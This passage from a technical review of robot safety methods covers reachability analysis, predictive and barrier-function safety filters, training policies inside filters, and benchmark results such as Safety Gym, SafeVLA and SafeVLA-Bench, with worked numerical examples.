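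The review by Hsu and colleagues puts the practical limit for reachability analysis at about six variables. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) still reports that the growth in computation with each added variable limits the use of reachability in robotics.

Some systems can be split into smaller parts, and Bansal and colleagues describe an exact calculation of this kind for a ten-variable model of a quadrotor drone near hover. When an exact split is not possible, engineers can treat some variables as disturbances, but the resulting safe set is smaller than necessary because the calculation assumes those variables always take their worst values.

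### Predictive filters

A grid covers every state, although the robot visits only a few of them. A predictive filter instead searches for a safe plan from the current state while the robot is running. In the version that Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, propose, the filter chooses a sequence of N actions that

minimises ‖a₀ − a_task‖

subject to:

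- each predicted state following from the one before, sᵢ₊₁ = f(sᵢ, aᵢ)
- every state meeting the safety constraints
- every action being within the actuator limits
- the last state, s_N, being in a terminal safe set.

The terminal safe set can be small and simple, such as the states in which the robot is standing still at a safe distance from everything, as long as a known controller can keep the robot there. The robot carries out only the first action of each plan, then the filter plans again from the next state.

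Suppose the robot approaching the wall at 2 metres a second plans every 0.1 seconds, with no other delay, and the policy always proposes holding that speed. When the robot is 1.3 metres from the wall, holding speed would leave 1.1 metres, which is enough to stop, so the filter lets the action through. At 1.1 metres, the same action would leave only 0.9 metres, which is not enough. The filter substitutes the gentlest braking that still allows a stop, about 1 metre per second squared. From the next step on, the robot has to brake fully.

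The plan also has to be long enough for this robot to stop, which takes one second, or ten steps. A five-step plan could slow it by only 1 metre a second, so the filter could not approve any action when the robot is moving at 2 metres a second, even in an empty hall.

If the filter cannot find a new plan, it continues with the rest of the previous one, which it has already checked, and then uses the terminal controller. This works as long as the robot moves as the model predicted. To allow for model errors, the 2018 method tightens the constraints so that the real robot stays within them with a chosen probability. Its simplified version assumes the model is perfect in some regions and keeps the robot inside them.

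An unexpected push can still put the robot in a state from which no plan meets the constraints. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, point out that the filter then fails to provide a safe action. They add a second optimisation problem that permits constraint violations but penalises them. This problem always has a solution, and they prove that, under their assumptions, solving it brings the robot back to states from which a plan can meet the constraints.

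A run-time filter can help a robot that has entered the buffer zone around an obstacle if the robot can still back out, but not once a collision is unavoidable. For example, a robot 0.8 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 2 metres a second would hit it at about 0.9 metres a second even if it braked fully at once.

Model predictive shielding simulates one fixed fallback, such as full braking, which takes less computation than searching for the best plan. It approves an action if the fallback could still bring the robot safely to the terminal set after it. It may intervene more often than a search would, because a filter that considers only braking will stop the robot even when there is room to swerve. If the braking rate is uncertain, the filter can simulate all possible outcomes together. For example, a robot moving at 2 metres a second with a braking rate between 1.5 and 2 metres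 per second squared would stop between 1 and 1.33 metres ahead, and that whole stretch must be clear.

### What is lost when the safety value is learned

A neural network can approximate V for systems that are too large for a grid. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) builds on DeepReach, a method that trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation at sampled states. This requires a model of the dynamics. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, instead adapted reinforcement learning to the problem, so that a robot or simulator could supply the experience. Their version of the Bellman equation includes a discount factor γ:

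V(s) = (1 − γ)g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

Without discounting, repeated updates may not converge to a single answer, but discounting gives less weight to distant failures. On the row of cells, a robot with nine free cells and a speed of 5 is certain to crash, because even the hardest braking takes it forwards 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 cells. The state's true value is −1, but with γ = 0.9 its discounted value is about +0.86, so a filter would treat it as safe. With γ = 0.99, the value is about −0.80 and the filter would correctly treat the state as unsafe.

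In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) studied the related problem of reaching a target without failing on the way. They proved that their discounted equation never classes a state as solvable when it isn't, and noted that the earlier equation for safety alone lacks this property. Their proof applies to the equation's exact solution, not to a neural network's approximation of it.

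If the network's approximation of V is 10 centimetres too high near the wall, the robot brakes 10 centimetres too late and hits the wall at about 0.6 metres a second. If the approximation is too low, the robot stops when it could have continued. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures such errors by comparing learned values with a numerical solution on a standard test problem. The same comparison can't be made for a 14-variable arm because no grid solution is available.

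Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, prove that their filter keeps the robot safe if it has the optimal value function, and acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold for an imperfect one. To compensate, they raise the threshold so that the filter intervenes while the estimated value is still above zero. This protects against any overestimate smaller than the increase, but the largest error is usually unknown.

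Statistical tests can give a probabilistic guarantee if the training environments and the real ones come from the same distribution. Distribution shift breaks that assumption, so the filter can become unreliable in the same unfamiliar scenes where the policy does.

A filter can also check the network's suggestions. In their reach-avoid work, Hsu and colleagues treat the learned safety policy as an "untrusted oracle" that proposes a backup plan, which the filter relies on only after a simulation verifies that it is safe. The guarantee then depends on the simulation and its model rather than the network's accuracy. Checking is harder for filters that work directly from camera images, such as the Skittles filter built by Nakamura and colleagues, because they may also have to learn the dynamics.

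### How the assumptions fail

Gurriet (2020), in *Applied Safety Critical Control*, observes that it is very difficult to turn theoretical guarantees into practical ones, and that engineers usually set safety margins by experience or rules of thumb. The robot approaching the wall shows how much harm a small error can do. In each of these cases, the filter believes that the robot is moving at 2 metres a second and commands full braking when the wall appears to be 1.2 metres away:

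| Error in the filter's model | Robot's speed on contact |
|---|---|
| The wall is 10 cm closer than the sensor indicates | 0.6 m/s |
| The delay is 0.2 seconds instead of 0.1 | 0.9 m/s |
| The robot is moving at 2.2 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| The obstacle is a person walking towards the robot at 0.5 m/s | 1.1 m/s |
| A heavy load halves the braking rate | 1.4 m/s |
| The camera misses a glass door well in front of the wall | 2.0 m/s |

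Control barrier functions, reachability methods and predictive filters usually assume that the robot knows its state. If the distance error is never more than 10 centimetres, the filter can subtract 10 centimetres from every distance reading. More generally, it can track all the states that fit the observations and approve only actions that are safe in all of them. This takes much more computation and still depends on a correct limit for sensor errors.

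**Dynamics and actuator limits.** A robust filter covers every braking rate within its assumed range, but gives no guarantee if the real rate falls below that range. A wider range protects against more surprises but shrinks the safe set. A CBF must account for the motors' maximum force, or the quadratic program may return a braking command that the robot cannot carry out. Predictive filters include actuator limits in the plan, but those limits may change as parts wear or the load increases.

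**Delay.** The total delay includes the time taken by the camera, the filter's computation and the brakes. If the robot is moving at 2 metres a second, a predictive filter that needs 50 milliseconds to find a plan adds 10 centimetres to the required distance.

**Hazards outside the model.** A filter can prevent only the failures its designer included. One that considers only the wall may brake so hard that the robot spills a cup of hot coffee. Hidden obstacles are easier to handle, because the filter can treat all unseen space as occupied. Hsu and colleagues prove in their review that a robot can avoid collisions in an unmapped, static environment if it always keeps enough visible free space to stop. If a shelf limits the view to 0.8 metres, the robot in this example can drive at no more than 1.6 metres a second. This method can fail if the camera marks a glass door as free space.

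Choosing a filter's assumptions is harder when people are moving near the robot. If the filter assumes that anyone might step in front of the robot at any moment, the robot may stop altogether, which researchers call the freezing robot problem. If it relies on predictions of what people will probably do, an unlikely movement can cause a collision. The review treats these assumptions as part of the robot's operational design domain, the conditions in which engineers expect it to work safely.

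A robot may be able to avoid each of two hazards separately but not both at once. Suppose a robot has a wall 1 centimetre ahead and a person 1 centimetre behind, walking towards it at 0.3 metres a second. With α = 10, one control barrier function (CBF) limits the robot's forward speed to 0.1 metres a second, and another requires at least 0.2 to keep clear of the person, so no speed satisfies both. The optimisation in the 2019 survey by Ames and colleagues can relax the task goal when that goal conflicts with safety, but this does not help when two safety constraints conflict.

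To avoid this situation, the filter has to account for both hazards before the robot enters the gap. A designer can define the margin as the smaller of the two distances and compute one safe set for the combined problem. But that adds the person's position and speed to the state, which makes exact reachability harder to compute.

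## Whether safety and task learning can be separated

A safety filter can keep a robot out of danger and still leave it unable to do its job. Suppose a robot moves one cell per step across a grid and must go around a wall to reach its goal. If its policy is frozen and always outputs "forwards", the robot moves up to the wall, where a perfect filter replaces every further "forwards" with "stay". This prevents a collision, but the robot never reaches its goal.

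Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect filter need not reduce the reward a policy can eventually achieve, although cases like this support the common view that filters inevitably reduce performance. Their theorem relies on strong assumptions and applies to policies that learn with the filter in place. A robot trained this way would learn to go round the wall.

### Stalling, oscillation and drift

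Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar problem in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, using a point robot and a round obstacle. The robot had a simple controller that steered it towards the goal and a filter that used a control barrier function (CBF). From some starting points, the robot stopped at the obstacle's edge and stayed there.

They then tuned the controller and the filter together, using simulated runs with the filter active. Afterwards, every run they plotted went round the obstacle and reached the goal. One resting point remained, as it must with this type of controller, but the slightest push now freed the robot. Because they tuned both, the experiment doesn't show whether a better controller alone would have been enough.

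A robot whose policy doesn't account for the filter can also oscillate near a limit, the chattering described earlier. According to *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026), a third problem is that frequent or large corrections can take the robot far from the behaviour its designers intended. A policy trained by imitation may then face situations that no demonstration covered.

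### The separation theorem

Oh and colleagues start from a safety-critical Markov decision process, which asks for the policy that

maximises E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to Pr(sₜ is outside the failure set at every step t) = 1

This version allows no failures, unlike a constrained Markov decision process. An action counts as safe only if every state that could follow it lies in Ω*, the largest safe set. The perfect filter φ changes a proposed action only if it is unsafe.

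Placing this filter between the learner and the robot creates a filtered process. If the policy proposes action a in state s, the robot carries out φ(s, a) and the learner receives the reward r(s, φ(s, a)). The learner needs no information about the filter, which is effectively part of its environment. On the grid, for example, "forwards" at the wall is an action that does nothing.

The theorem makes three claims about learning in the filtered process:

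- The robot stays in Ω* throughout training, whatever the policy proposes.
- A reinforcement learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges on the filtered one.
- If the learned policy's expected return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered process, then the same policy, run through the same filter, is within ε of the best safe policy.

The proof of the third claim compares two equations for the best achievable value of a state. In the safety-critical problem, the equation is

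V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] }

where s′ is the next state. In the filtered process, the maximum is over all actions, but the robot carries out φ(s, a):

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE[V(s′)] }

The filter replaces every unsafe proposal with a safe action and leaves safe proposals unchanged, so the robot can carry out the same actions in both problems. The two maxima are therefore equal. With discounting, each equation has only one bounded solution, so the best values are equal too. After training, the same policy and filter produce the same actions as before, so the return is the same.

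With γ = 0.9, the nine-move route round the wall has a return of 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. Proposing "forwards" at the wall wastes one step, which lowers the return to about 0.39 even if every later choice is perfect. A learner that tries both actions often enough will learn to turn instead. The frozen policy does not learn from this difference and receives no reward.

### What the theorem assumes

The result depends on all of these conditions:

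- Ω* contains at least one state and includes its own boundary.
- Every training episode starts in Ω*.
- The dynamics and rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- A perfect filter exists and does not change over time.
- The states, actions, dynamics, rewards and filter meet technical conditions that make the probabilities well defined.
- The learned policy chooses actions from the current state, by a rule that stays fixed once training ends.
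- For convergence, the algorithm's own requirements, such as suitable step sizes and enough exploration, still hold with the filter in place.

A robot with a camera does not meet some of these conditions, because an image rarely reveals the full state and nobody can compute Ω* exactly for a complex arm. The theorem does not apply at all to a frozen vision-language-action model if the filter is added after training, because the policy was not trained with the filter in place.

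The theorem also guarantees only the return of the best *safe* policy. In the earlier example of a shortcut that earns 10 and crashes in 1% of episodes, a perfect filter would rule out the shortcut and the robot would earn 8 by taking the detour. The safety requirement lowers the return by 2, but the filter adds no further loss. If a filter uses a smaller safe set, the same argument gives the best policy within that set. A filter that requires unnecessarily wide clearances might rule out a narrow gap and force the robot to take a longer route.

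### Tests of the theorem

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem in the car simulations mentioned earlier, from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without hitting four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it received more reward for driving fast along a circle, and again had to avoid crossing a wall.

They trained policies with two kinds of filter. The value-based filter used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy, and approved the action only if the car could stop without a violation. The baselines were Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm. In the SAC runs, each episode ended at the first violation. Each method had five training runs, with 100,000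 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle.

The rollout-based filter allowed no violations in any run. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either baseline. On Goal, policies trained with either filter achieved about the same return as SAC, while CPO needed much longer training to reach the same level. On Circle, the rollout-based filter led to the highest return and the fastest learning, probably because it prevented attempts that would have ended at the wall.

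These counts cover only task training. Learning the fallback policy and safety values took another two million simulated steps, 20 times the budget for Goal. The rollout-based filter also had a simulator for its predictions, a large advantage over a filter on a physical robot.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler experiment in *FAITH* that allows a closer check because they could calculate the best safe return. A point on a line had to stay within 1 unit of the centre, although the reward was highest 2 units away. The best safe controller scored −219.37. A policy trained through an exact filter scored −219.40 and one trained through a learned filter scored −220.64, both with no violations.

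### Why learning inside a filter can stall

The theorem describes where a successful algorithm ends up, but doesn't establish how long it takes or whether a practical algorithm gets there. Suppose a filter lets a robot's hand approach a glass at no more than 0.1 metres a second. Proposed speeds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 all produce the same movement, next state and reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Many algorithms improve a policy by following the slope of its estimated value, but the slope is flat across these proposals, so it gives no indication that 0.2 is closer to a safe proposal than 0.9.

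The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared difference between the proposed and executed actions. In principle, this need not change the robot's best behaviour, because a policy can propose the corrected actions itself and earn the same reward without a penalty. Markgraf and colleagues found that, with an algorithm that samples its actions at random, the penalty clearly improved returns on a pendulum and a quadrotor and slightly improved them on a building's energy system. It slightly reduced returns on a navigation task in which the best route passes close to obstacles.

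The filter can also be made the last layer of the policy, so that the training algorithm can calculate how each correction depends on the proposed action. Aliasing did more harm in this arrangement, and some training runs failed to converge. With additional loss terms, the arrangement matched or beat the penalty method for policies that don't sample their actions, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

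Engineers also have to decide which action to record when the robot executes a different action from the one the policy proposed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends training the value estimate on the executed action, because otherwise the outcome is attributed to an action the robot never took. The theorem's filtered process uses the proposed action, which is consistent because the filter is part of the environment. Algorithms that learn only from their current policy's data need the proposed action, while others can use either.

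### Training with a filter or adding one later

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) of the University of Toronto measured how much a policy gains from training with its filter. They made three changes to ordinary reinforcement learning: filtering the training actions with a predictive filter, penalising corrections and starting every episode from a state that the filter could keep safe.

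A simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, with a maximum score of 250. The position limits were 5% smaller than the path, so perfect tracking would have violated them. A policy trained without the filter scored 222.1 when run without it and 200.2 with it. A policy trained with all three changes scored 214.1 with the filter, and its commands changed less than half as abruptly.

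A simpler method, ordinary training with a penalty for breaking the limits, achieved much of this gain. Its policy scored 210.3 under the filter, and scores varied by about 14 points within each method. The methods differed more in safety during training, where the policy with the simple penalty broke the limits in 67% of steps, compared with 0.22% for the policy trained with the filter.

Tests on a real drone gave a similar result. Each policy made five flights with the filter on. Out of a maximum score of 375, the policy trained without a filter or penalty averaged 263.5, the one trained with the simple penalty 311.7 and the one trained with the filter 316.1.

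Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect in a version of the Circle task. Their policy scored 19.20 when it trained through the filter and 8.96 when it didn't. The filter itself may account for some of the difference, because it learned from the policy's data and so wasn't the same in both cases. But when they kept the finished filter fixed and trained a new policy through it, that policy scored 18.46 with no violations, so an existing filter can work with a new policy.

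*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) extended the theorem to two-player games. It proved that if both players act safely, perfect filtering preserves equilibrium strategies, in which neither player can gain by switching to another safe strategy.

Wu and colleagues tested the approach with four-legged robots that tried to reach a touchdown line on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. They first trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail, then trained a game-playing policy inside that filter. They compared this policy with four others trained by different safe learning methods, both with and without the same filter added after training. This table gives the results for their method and two of the others. In the symmetric game both robots try to score,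 and in the other game one robot attacks and one defends.

| Training method | Symmetric: wins | Symmetric: no violation | Attack and defence: wins | Attack and defence: no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Same policy, filter added later | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Lagrangian method | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| Same policy, filter added later | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |
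| Trained inside the filter | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |

In the symmetric game, adding the filter made the other policies safer and changed their win rates by no more than 7.4 percentage points. But in the attack-and-defence game, the win rate of the policy whose training episodes ended at a violation fell by 22 points with the filter, and the policy was no safer. Wu and colleagues explain that policies trained without the filter kept proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the filter had to intervene often. They say their own policy learned to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections.

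They also tried the attack-and-defence game on a real robot against a person, with ten rounds in each role. Their policy succeeded in seven rounds as attacker and seven as defender, while the best of the other policies succeeded in five as attacker and six as defender. The other policies ran without a filter in these trials, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from training with a filter and how much from using one during the game.

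Adding a filter after training does not always reduce performance this much. Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk at a commanded velocity, then froze the policy and added a CBF filter that changed only that command. Over 4,096 runs, the frozen policy entered a protected area in 12 and kept 97% of its unfiltered return. A policy trained through their learned filter entered a protected area in 2 runs and kept the same share. The frozen policy probably performed well because it had learned to follow many velocity commands, so the corrected commands resembled those it was trained on. A filter that changes individual joint movements may not have this advantage.

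### Dependence on the filter

A policy that trains inside a filter may never learn to avoid danger by itself. On the grid, driving at the wall costs one wasted step, and if the reward were not discounted it would cost nothing. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured this dependence by switching the filter off after training:

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200.2 | 222.1 |
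| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policy that scored best with the filter was nearly useless without it. Raising the correction penalty from 1 to 10 removed almost all of the task score's dependence on the filter, with a loss of 3.4 points. Every policy still broke the safety limits without the filter, although higher penalties reduced the number of violations.

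Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, found that policies trained by SAC with a safety filter collided in 98% of episodes when the filter was removed. They identify two causes. Action aliasing led the algorithm to overvalue unsafe proposed actions, because the filter had always prevented their consequences. The filter had also kept the robots away from near-collisions, so the training data contained few examples of how to escape them.

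A filter can be worth removing because of the information and computing time it needs. For a team of 20 robots, Gadipudi and colleagues' central filter needed every robot's state and proposed action and took 16.9 milliseconds per step, while the policy alone took 0.6 milliseconds per robot. To make the policy safe without the filter, they trained it only on executed actions. They also generated artificial near-collisions, computed the filter's correction for each one and trained the policy to imitate those corrections.

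The resulting policies, which used only local sensing, had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about one in 600 episodes. When the policies received the whole scene, up to 8.3% of episodes in one setting ended in a collision.

For robots that control their velocity directly, they also prove a limit on how far small imitation errors can take the robot past the filter's boundary. If the policy never exceeds the filter's permitted approach speed by more than ν, the robot never crosses the boundary by more than ν/α, where α is the CBF constant. With α at 10 per second and an excess of 0.05 metres a second, the limit is 5 millimetres. Their bound on the probability of a collision also requires the artificial training states to cover the situations that the robots encounter in use, so distribution shift can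 invalidate it.

### Training through a faulty filter

If a safety filter fails to block some unsafe behaviour, training for reward can lead the policy to learn that behaviour. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to control a point on a line, passing its actions through a control barrier function (CBF) filter that ignored the limit on acceleration. With a permissive filter setting, the policy scored −187.46, well above the best safe score of −219.37, but no run was safe. With a cautious setting, 99.95% of runs were safe, but the score fell to −241.39.

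The value-based filter in the car experiments was also imperfect, but it reduced violations. One likely reason is that those episodes ended at a violation, so the policy lost future reward whenever the filter failed. Engineers can keep this incentive during training even if they expect the filter to catch most mistakes.

Some faults appear only after training. Suppose a policy trained in a dry simulated hall has learned to drive towards walls at 2 metres a second and let the filter brake. On the wet floor from the earlier example, the same filter brakes too late and the robot hits the wall. If a correction penalty had taught the policy to slow to 1 metre a second before the filter needed to act, the robot would have had room to stop.

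## Experiments with safety built into training

A policy that runs without a filter has to avoid danger by itself. To test how well training can teach this, researchers have relied almost entirely on simulation, where software can count every violation.

### Safety Gym and its successor

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box to a target. The robot is a simple point, a wheeled car or a four-legged machine. Danger zones, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects get in its way, and their layout changes in every episode, so a policy cannot just repeat one safe path. The simulator counts the time steps in which the robot touches something forbidden or stands in a danger zone.

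Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* set a cost budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode, so a robot could spend 2.5% of its time in danger zones and still meet the constraint. Training took 10 million steps, or 100 million for the four-legged robot. The baseline was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained without the cost constraint.

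Averaged over 18 tasks, a Lagrangian version of PPO removed 97% of the cost above the limit but kept only 24% of the reward. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) kept 78% of the reward but removed only 41% of the excess cost. This contradicted earlier experiments by Achiam and colleagues, in which CPO had kept to its cost limit better than a Lagrangian baseline. Ray and colleagues attributed the difference to approximation errors in CPO, which seemed to matter more on these harder tasks. The four-legged robot learned to run when training ignored costs, but got almost no reward under Lagrangian training.

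Safety Gym relied on a software interface that received no updates after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University's PKU-Alignment group, rebuilt Safety Gym on a maintained physics engine and added camera images, new robots and teams of robots. It also included 16 algorithms. Oh and colleagues used Safety-Gymnasium for the car experiments described earlier.

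The newer results are mixed too. Lagrangian PPO exceeded the budget on 6 of 20 navigation tasks, and CPO exceeded it on 12. In four of the five button-pressing tasks, Lagrangian PPO earned less than a tenth of the unconstrained reward, and in one of those four it also exceeded the budget. Both methods did better on six tasks where the only constraint was a speed limit. CPO met the limit on all six and Lagrangian PPO on five. Ji and colleagues used no physical robots and caution that their results may not transfer to real safety-critical uses.

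### How SafeVLA exposed a robot to hazards

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied constrained training to a vision-language-action (VLA) model for household robots. They started from SPOC, a policy trained by imitation in simulation. SPOC receives a written instruction and images from two cameras, and picks one of 20 actions, such as driving 20 centimetres or moving the arm 10 centimetres.

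A policy can learn from a penalty only if it sometimes incurs it. The training therefore drew on 150,000 computer-generated indoor scenes and a library of 800,000 objects, and concentrated on five situations that often lead to trouble:

- **Corners:** the robot gets stuck or keeps colliding in a tight space.
- **Blind spots:** the robot hits something that it saw earlier but can no longer see.
- **Fragile collections:** while handling one object, the robot disturbs others standing close by.
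- **Critical points:** the robot knocks down something unstable, such as a knife on the edge of a table.
- **Dangerous equipment:** the robot touches a forbidden object, such as a lit stove.

Programs label these events from the simulator's exact record of positions and contacts. To find unstable objects, for example, a program gives every object a tiny push, records which ones move and then restores the scene. If the robot has disturbed one of those objects, the cost rises by 1. When a violation involves a sequence of events, the program assigns the cost to the last step, even if an earlier step was the real mistake.

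All five hazards count towards one total, with one budget and one Lagrange multiplier. Zhang and colleagues set the budget at 20% of the total for FLaRe, a version of the same policy trained with reinforcement learning for task success alone. For finding an object, the budget came to about 2.3 violations per episode. It therefore depends on how unsafe FLaRe was rather than on a judgement of how many violations a household could tolerate.

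Training used eight H100 graphics processors and ran for 15 million simulated steps on the simpler tasks and 25 million on the hardest. The safety cost usually fell below the budget within the first million steps, and success also rose faster in that period than afterwards. *SafeDojo* criticises this type of training for needing too much experience and exploring unsafely, and replaces much of the trial and error with predictions from a video world model.

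### What the constrained training achieved

The accompanying benchmark, Safety-CHORES, has three tasks: finding an object, picking one up, and fetching one from elsewhere in the house. The tests used 171 to 200 scenes per task, in houses that were not used in training. The table gives the task success rate and the average cost per episode for four versions of the policy. The third version uses FLaRe's reward with an added fixed penalty for violations.

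| Training | Find: success | Find: cost | Pick up: success | Pick up: cost | Fetch: success | Fetch: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (SPOC) | 43.0% | 13.5 | 86.0% | 10.3 | 14.0% | 14.0 |
| Task reward (FLaRe) | 82.2% | 12.4 | 91.2% | 7.1 | 60.5% | 43.4 |
| Task reward and fixed penalty | 75.0% | 4.8 | 91.8% | 7.5 | 45.0% | 18.2 |
| Constrained (SafeVLA) | 86.5% | 1.9 | 92.8% | 0.4 | 63.7% | 8.1 |

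Total safety cost across the three tasks was 84% lower than with FLaRe, while success was about 3 percentage points higher on average. On Safety Gym, similar reductions in cost had removed most of the reward. The results likely differ partly because avoiding collisions helps a household robot finish its task, since a robot that keeps bumping into a door frame runs out of time. FLaRe's unsafe runs also tended to be its failed ones, with a correlation of −0.39 between cost and success.

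A breakdown for the finding task supports this explanation. Corner collisions fell from 7.8 to 0.5 per episode and accounted for about 70% of the total reduction. Blind-spot collisions fell less, from 3.7 to 1.1, and made up most of the remaining cost. Contact with dangerous equipment rose from 0.02 to 0.065 per episode. Over 200 episodes that is about 4 violations against 13, so one or two bad runs could explain the increase. But training on a single total provides little incentive to reduce rare events, because brushing a wall counts as much as touching a stove. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their costs ignore severity.

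The fetching task was still far from safe, with an average of about eight violations per episode. The paper reports average costs but no safe success rate, so it is unclear how many runs had no violations. *ShieldVLA* (2026) argues more generally that Lagrangian fine-tuning of VLA models often fails to eliminate violations or makes the robot too cautious.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the lighting, the colours of walls and floors, and the materials of objects. With all three changes at once, the constrained policy's cost for finding an object rose from 1.9 to 3.2, and its success rate fell from 86.5% to 81.7%. Changing the colours alone had a larger effect on fetching, raising the cost to 15.3 from 8.1 or 9.0 under normal conditions (the paper gives both figures). All these costs were still well below FLaRe's in unchanged scenes. When the instructions were reworded with synonyms, FLaRe's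 cost for finding an object more than tripled, to 41.5, while the constrained policy's rose only to 2.5.

The researchers also ran a pick-up policy on a real two-armed robot. They report that it avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation, but they give no counts of successes or violations. Separate vision models converted the camera images into object positions for the policy, so the trial shows little about whether a policy that works directly from images would detect a hazard in a real kitchen.

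### Task success and safe success in current models

Most VLA models have had no safety training of this kind. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, a different group, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), measured how safely such models complete ordinary tasks. They used two popular benchmarks unchanged, LIBERO for tabletop tasks and RoboCasa-365 for kitchen tasks, and scored the recorded movements afterwards.

A run counts as unsafe if it breaks any of up to eight limits. For example, contact forces may not exceed 200 newtons, objects that are not part of the task may not move more than 5 millimetres, and an object being moved may not tilt more than 15 degrees. A limit does not apply when the task requires breaking it, such as when the robot has to tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

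In the table below, safe success means completing the task without breaking any limit, including limits unrelated to collisions. The safe success rate equals the task success rate minus the published rate of unsafe successes.

| Model | Tasks | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Tabletop | 69.4% | 58.6% |
| π0.5 | Tabletop | 96.6% | 75.2% |
| VLA-Adapter | Tabletop | 97.6% | 80.6% |
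| π0.5 | Kitchen | 42.3% | 22.5% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Kitchen | 81.9% | 44.2% |

Fifteen of the 18 tabletop policies finished more than 90% of their tasks, yet each broke a limit in 18% to 28% of runs. In the kitchen, 38% to 56% of each policy's successes were unsafe. More capable policies had more safe successes because they finished more tasks, but their successes were no less likely to be unsafe. Among five kitchen policies that faced the same starting positions, task success ranged from 43% to 82%, while the unsafe share of successes stayed between 45% and 48%.

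Further training for task success doesn't seem to close this gap. Two of the tabletop policies had also been trained with reinforcement learning, and they broke limits in 22% and 24% of runs, about as often as the policies trained only by imitation.

These percentages depend on where the limits are set. The 200-newton limit comes from a standard for robots that work beside people and is used here as a rough proxy for damage to furniture and objects. Simulated contact forces can also be inaccurate, and the typical force violation on a tabletop lasted a single control step. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every policy broke a limit in every successful run. Fan and colleagues suggest that the task itself may be the cause. Moderate changes to the limits had little effect on the ranking of policies, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the absolute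 rates.

A small trial on a real SO-101 arm showed the same problem. People labelled videos of its runs for two of the eight kinds of violation, and 4 of the 26 successful runs were unsafe.

### Safety from recorded behaviour

The same scores can serve as training data. Fan and colleagues recorded 1,600 simulated runs of π0.5 on one group of tabletop tasks and formed 607 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair started from the same position and finished the task, but only one was safe. A reward for task success would have been the same for both. The researchers then trained a small set of added weights to make the safe run in each pair more likely.

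From new starting positions, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training attempts, while task success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. About one run in 11 was still unsafe. The best attempt reached 94.5% safe runs, so the outcome depends noticeably on chance in training.

PREFINE, the preference method introduced earlier, needs no new runs from the robot, only its 100 safe and 20 unsafe recordings. Since two recordings almost never contain exactly the same state, Verma and colleagues build their comparisons one state at a time. For a state s in a safe recording, the recorded action is the preferred one, a⁺. The policy being trained supplies the alternative, a⁻. Training then minimises

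−log σ(β[log(π(a⁺ | s)/π_ref(a⁺ | s)) − log(π(a⁻ | s)/π_ref(a⁻ | s))]) − w log π(a⁺ | s)

where π_ref is the original policy, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β and w are weights chosen in advance. The first term rewards the new policy for making the recorded action more likely than the original policy did, relative to the alternative. With β = 1, for instance, doubling the probability of the recorded action and halving that of the alternative lowers this term from 0.69 to 0.22. For an unsafe recording the roles are reversed, so the recorded action becomes the one to avoid, and the last term disappears.

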